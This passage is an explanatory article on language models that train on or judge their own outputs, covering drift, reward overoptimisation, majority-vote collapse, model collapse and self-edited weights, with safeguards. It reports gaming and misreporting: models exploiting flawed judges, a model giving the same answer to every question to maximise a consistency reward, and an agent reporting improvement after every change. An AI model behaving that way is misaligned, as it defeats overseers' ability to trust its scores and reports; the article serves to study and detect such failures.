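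Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't reliably tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning on open-ended questions, though they say they can't separate this from other causes, such as a mismatch between the training questions and the tests. Their measurements complicate this explanation a little. Gemma 3 4B gave the right verdict 81% to 89% of the time on a sample of MATH problems, depending on the prompt, but only 53% to 60% of the time on the logic puzzles. Yet it gained far more from training on the puzzles. One possible reason is that it had less room to improve on MATH, where it started at 76%. The OpenThoughts3 questions may also have been harder to judge than the MATH sample.

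### Evidence of sharpening

If self-training only sharpens a model, the model should solve more problems in a single attempt but not many more when given many attempts. Qi and colleagues tested this by counting a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was right. On the logic puzzles, three rounds of self-training raised Gemma 3 4B's single-attempt accuracy from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share solved within 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 93.8% to 94.0%.

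This fits the sharpening account well, since training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Qi and colleagues report no 32-attempt figure for the models trained with true labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether those labels would have let the model solve more puzzles within 32 attempts. After three rounds, the model could solve 78.8% of the puzzles in 32 attempts but only 44.1% on the first attempt, which suggests that its underlying ability wasn't what limited its single-attempt score. A more accurate judge could have used that difference for further training.

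## Why does repeated self-evaluation drift, and what prevents it?

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are right, 40% are errors it detects when it checks them, and 20% are errors it accepts. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 60, of which 40 are right. If training reproduces the accepted answers exactly, the updated model is right 67% of the time and wrong 33% of the time. The next round changes nothing, because the model now accepts everything it writes.

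Training raised accuracy from 40% to 67%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers that the model accepts from 20% to 33% of all its answers. The model overstated its accuracy by 20 points when it accepted 60% of its answers, and it overstates it by 33 points now that it accepts all of them. This growing gap between an evaluator's scores and ground truth is called drift. More filtering can't reverse it, because there were two right answers for every accepted error at the start and the filter never changes that ratio.

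Errors that the evaluator approves stop the improvement but don't by themselves lower accuracy. Accuracy can fall when training exploits flaws in the evaluator's scores, the answers lose variety, or the evaluator itself changes.

### Training against an imperfect score

The judge in the example only accepts or rejects answers. Suppose it instead scores right answers 0.8 and the errors it endorses 0.9, perhaps because the errors sound more confident. With the exp(r/β) weighting described earlier and β = 0.1, the ratio of endorsed errors to right answers then grows by a factor of 2.7 in every round of training. Accuracy falls from 67% to 42% after one round and 21% after two, while the average score rises from 0.83 to 0.86 and then 0.88, so anyone who saw only the scores would think the model was improving.

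In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect under controlled conditions. They used one reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models, called proxies, on its labels. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the original reward model, the "gold" one, scored the results. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. When they optimised by picking the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

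R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, R peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 lowers it by a quarter. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data held up better.

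A score can also be too high without any drift. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the winner's score, as it did with the critics' estimates. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. *Excess self-confirmation* (Mingguang Chen, 2026) addresses how to distinguish this curse from drift in closed evaluation loops. A simple way to tell them apart is to have the same judge score the winner again. If the high score was luck, the new one will be lower on average. If the judge mistakes an error for good work, it will give the same high score every time, so exposing the error takes information from outside the judge.

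### Less variety and a changing judge

Training a model on its own preferences tends to make its answers less varied, because the training favours answers that are already common. Filtering then has fewer different answers to choose from. If the share of correct attempts at a question falls from 30% to 5%, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct falls from 94% to 34%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when the reward is agreement with the majority, continued training drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

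When a model judges its own outputs, training it also changes how it judges. This can help, as it did when Gemma 3 4B became better at rejecting wrong logic solutions. But it can also do harm, because a model trained to repeat an error it had approved may become more confident in that error.

Freezing the judge prevents such changes, but the generator can still learn to exploit a frozen judge, as the student in the adversarial distillation experiment did. Some self-judges are uninformative from the start. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent repeatedly changed its files and reported an improvement every time, so a program that relied on its reports accepted every change.

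### Majority vote as a reward

Training on majority votes combines these problems, because the judge is the model's current distribution of answers. The model writes many answers to a question, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues used this reward in TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which trains a model on the test questions without the correct answers.

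*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 answers from 66.4% to 85.2% on a set of 500 MATH problems. After training, a single answer was more accurate on average than the majority vote had been before training, so the model had learned to do more than repeat its original votes.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) continued such training for longer. They trained the same model with 16 questions per step and 32 answers per question, and compared majority-vote rewards with rewards based on the correct answers. They measured accuracy on three mathematics contests outside the training data.

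When models trained on questions from MATH or past AIME contests, majority-vote rewards matched true labels in peak accuracy. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose at a similar rate under both. With majority-vote rewards, it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while with true labels it kept rising slowly. At its peak, the model trained on majority votes was about twice as accurate as the original model and reached about 75% of the final accuracy under true labels. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data led to a similar collapse.

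When accuracy collapsed, the model's reward and its KL divergence from the original model both jumped. Shafayat and colleagues then read its outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. The reward explains this behaviour, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent and so earns the maximum reward on every question without solving any of them.

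The collapse did not occur when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer per problem, and accuracy stayed high. Once all its answers to a problem agree, that problem no longer changes the model. They suspect that a large set of new questions keeps pushing the model towards agreement until it learns the shortcut of giving the same answer to every question.

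They tested three remedies. The simplest was early stopping, or keeping the version of the model that does best on a small labelled set. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, was enough to find a good stopping point. The second was to collect all the votes from the original model before training began, which also kept training stable and gave results similar to those of updated votes. Finally, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented the collapse through three passes and brought accuracy close to that of training with true labels on the full set. They could identify the easy problems without labels by measuring how often the model's answers agreed.

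R-Zero, a 2025 system by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, makes its training problems harder as it goes. One copy of a model invents problems, and another solves them and trains on its own majority-vote answers. The first copy is rewarded most for problems on which the second's answers are about evenly split. Correct labels would be most useful on these problems, but majority votes are least reliable there. Over three rounds, the accuracy of the voted labels, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 79% to 63%.

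### When wrong votes cancel out

Early in training, votes work almost as well as true labels, even though they are often wrong. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the way each update adds up the gradients from a whole batch of questions. A question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question, so a wrong label does little harm unless many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

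Random errors don't do that. Suppose a program flips each reward, from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, with probability ε. The expected reward for an answer with true reward r is then

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

When a fraction ε of the rewards is flipped, subtracting the group's average removes the constant ε and leaves the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% flipped, the expected update is 40% as long but still points in the right direction.

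Wilson and colleagues compared flipping labels at random with flipping them by a rule that marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. For each case, they estimated the cosine similarity between the expected update and the update that true labels would give. Sampling error can push these estimates slightly above 1.

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
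|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30% of the rewards were flipped according to answer length, training would on average have moved the model slightly away from the right answers. Majority votes gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of answers in the same test, but those errors behaved like random ones, and the similarity was 1.00. A learned reward model reached 0.98, a small shortfall that larger batches can't remove because the reward model favours the same kinds of answer on every question.

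What a model learns from other questions can correct an error it has endorsed, although the opening example treated such errors as permanent. In one batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the update based on the votes still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. On the 134 hardest problems of a separate test, the original model's vote was wrong 66 times. After 20 steps of training, the vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would have changed from drawing new answers alone.

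Training on true labels still produced a better model. On 500 MATH problems, 20 steps of training on majority votes raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for true labels. But the accuracy of the majority vote over 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote-based training, while true labels raised it to 84.5%. So the self-trained model mostly learned to give its majority answer on the first try, much as the sharpening account predicts.

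These findings are compatible with the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, because Wilson and colleagues' runs used about 5,000 questions, while accuracy on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. There were also early signs of trouble, as the share of answers with a readable final result fell from 84% to 75% between steps 8 and 20, and errors built up slightly faster than random ones would over nine consecutive steps. A model that gives the same answer to every question is the extreme case of errors in the same direction.

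The two groups disagree somewhat about remedies. Wilson and colleagues found that the original model's votes, though nearly as accurate as the current model's, gave much less of the correct update. Shafayat and colleagues found them about as good and more stable. But Wilson and colleagues measured the direction of individual updates, while Shafayat and colleagues measured the accuracy of the trained model. Wilson and colleagues also recommend fresh and varied questions. On DAPO, however, the collapse began before the model had gone through all the problems once, so new questions evidently aren't enough to prevent it.

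Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which improve at mathematics even with some rewards unrelated to correctness. Part of the gain attributed to majority votes may therefore have other causes.

### Model collapse

Shafayat and colleagues call what they saw "model collapse", but the term usually refers to a problem that involves no judge. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before it, without filtering the text for quality. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive or nonsensical text.

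Sampling alone can eliminate rare content. If a phrase makes up 1% of a model's output, a sample of 100 outputs will miss it 37% of the time. A model trained only on such a sample will not produce the phrase, and neither will its successors.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this result depends on discarding the old data. The models didn't collapse when each new one learned from the original real data together with all the generated data so far. In linear regression, a simple method for predicting numbers, the error due to noise grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the last, so after ten generations it is ten times as large. If the data accumulate, generation i adds only about 1/i² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error.

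Also in 2024, Feng and colleagues trained models on generated data filtered by a verifier, in tasks that included summarising news. They found that even an imperfect verifier could prevent the decline. In their simplified theory, label errors are random, and training succeeds if the verifier keeps more correct labels than wrong ones. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that random errors cancel out.

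Neither keeping real data nor filtering with a verifier removes errors that the system judges to be correct. Real data stops rare content from disappearing, but it may not cover a new question on which the model is confidently wrong. If the verifier accepts the mistakes the model tends to make, they will stay in the filtered data as systematic errors, not random ones.

### Models that edit their own weights

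In November 2026, two research groups published experiments in which a language model edits its own weights by writing a program that changes selected values, without gradient-based training. These experiments are useful for studying drift because both groups compared models on problems that were not used to choose the edits.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the 27-billion-weight model Qwen3.5 received a set of practice problems and its own graded answers. The model could inspect its weights, run code and compare edited and unedited versions of itself on practice problems. At the end of a session, it either submitted its edit or withdrew it.

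Some sessions included an extra check. Before the model made its final decision, the program tested the edit once on reserved problems that the model couldn't see. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight such sessions. Two of the three edits it submitted significantly raised accuracy on 490 new problems, from the original model's 57.2% to 61.3% and 63.8%. Without the extra check, the model withdrew its edit in one session and gained only 1.1 points in another.

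The extra check may have helped the model reject poor edits, but two sessions without it are too few to tell. When the decision was left to the smaller 9-billion-weight version, it submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Part of the gain probably came from the best edits reducing the number of unfinished answers. The original model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. Each session started from the original weights, so the 63.8% edit did not build on the 61.3% one.

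Zhang and Li (2026) let edits build on one another in *Recursive Self-Editing*. In each generation, Qwen3.8-27B studied its graded answers to 500 new problems and wrote eight candidate edits in separate sessions. The program tested every candidate on a hidden set of 500 problems, with four answers per problem, and kept the best one if it beat the current model. The edited model then wrote the next set of edits.

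Over five generations, accuracy on the hidden set rose 2.50 points, from 73.95% to 76.45%, with successive gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. A gain of 0.10 points equals two more right answers out of 2,000. On a separate test of 500 problems that played no part in selection, accuracy rose 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%. Zhang and Li give no margin of error for that gain.

The winner's curse is a likely reason for the difference. The loop picked the best of eight noisy results on the same problems in each generation, and also showed the model earlier candidates' scores. *Third Eye* (2026) measured this inflation in experiments with eight starting models. There was no inflation with one candidate, but choosing the best of three and reporting its score on the same problems overstated the gain by 2.09 points. The gap in Zhang and Li's results is only 1.05 points, or 21 answers,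 so chance could also explain it.

Both systems relied on information from outside the model, including the correct answers to its practice problems. Zhang and Li's system never used the model's own judgment to decide whether to keep an edit. The experiments show that a model can suggest useful changes to itself when something else measures the results.

### What each safeguard covers

The available safeguards address different causes of drift.

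| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved test with true answers | Detects a fall in accuracy from any cause | Repeated use for selection inflates its scores |
| Running a program or checking a formal proof | Endorsed errors and a changing judge | Gaps in the tests, loss of variety |
| Separate judge | Errors peculiar to the generator, a changing judge | Errors that both share |
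| Fresh real data | Loss of variety, and endorsed errors that the data contradict | Questions the data don't cover |
| Early stopping | Exploited scores, loss of variety | Endorsed errors that were there from the start |

Detecting drift takes far fewer labels than correcting it. In the opening example, the model accepts all its answers after one round, though a third are wrong. If a person checked 100 of those answers at random, the estimated accuracy would usually fall within about 9 points of the true 67%. This check would be enough to show that the model's own figure of 100% is false, but it would correct only the errors in the sample.

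A reserved test also has to stay separate from the decisions it evaluates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that loops consistently overestimated their progress, and recommends reporting a score, with its standard error, on problems the loop never used. Using more problems for selection isn't always the best use of computing time. It improved results in some of the paper's experiments, but made no detectable difference in one where the smaller set allowed ten times as much searching.

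Even a sound test of each new version can miss later problems because, as *Third Eye* points out, the current score doesn't show how the model will respond to its next update. In 32 runs, a rule for accepting updates called REPLAY did no better than leaving the model unchanged (estimated difference −0.27 points, interval −0.80 to 0.21). A self-evaluation loop should therefore at least beat leaving the model unchanged. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) proposes a harder comparison, in which the original model gets the same amount of computation to search for good answers, since extra search alone may explain a gain.

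Mechanical checks are the most dependable safeguard where they exist. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and observe that the strongest demonstrated improvements follow the same order. Training the model doesn't change a proof checker, and a confident tone doesn't affect its result. But the checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given formal statement, which may not be what the author meant. Program tests have more gaps, and a model trained against them for long enough may learn to exploit those gaps.

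A separate judge helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose, in the opening example, that a second judge accepts every right answer and detects three quarters of the endorsed errors. Then 89% of the accepted answers are right, instead of 67%. If the judge learned from similar text and detects only a quarter of those errors, the figure is 73%. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* also warns that an audit may confirm a gain that isn't real when its grader shares errors with the one that guided the system's development.

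The judge also needs to see the material the system is supposed to follow. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges that couldn't. When the system revised its work based on their reports, the work ended up worse than it started on two of three sets of tasks and about the same on the third. On instruction following, the system did worse with these reports than with no report, and the loss grew with each round. Using a more capable judge didn't make up for the missing material.

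Early stopping worked for Shafayat and colleagues because accuracy had a clear peak. In the opening example, accuracy rises to 67% and stays there, so there is no better earlier version to go back to.

For some tasks, all of these safeguards are weak or unavailable. When a model has to choose a research direction or a long-term policy, no program can check the choice, the result may take years to appear, and experts may disagree about what counts as a good one. A second model can evaluate the choice, but it has probably learned from much the same text. Without true labels, developers can only watch for warning signs, such as the sudden jump in reward and KL divergence that accompanied the collapse on DAPO. Errors that the model endorses produce no such sign, because a rising acceptance rate looks the same whether the model is improving or only losing the ability to find its mistakes.
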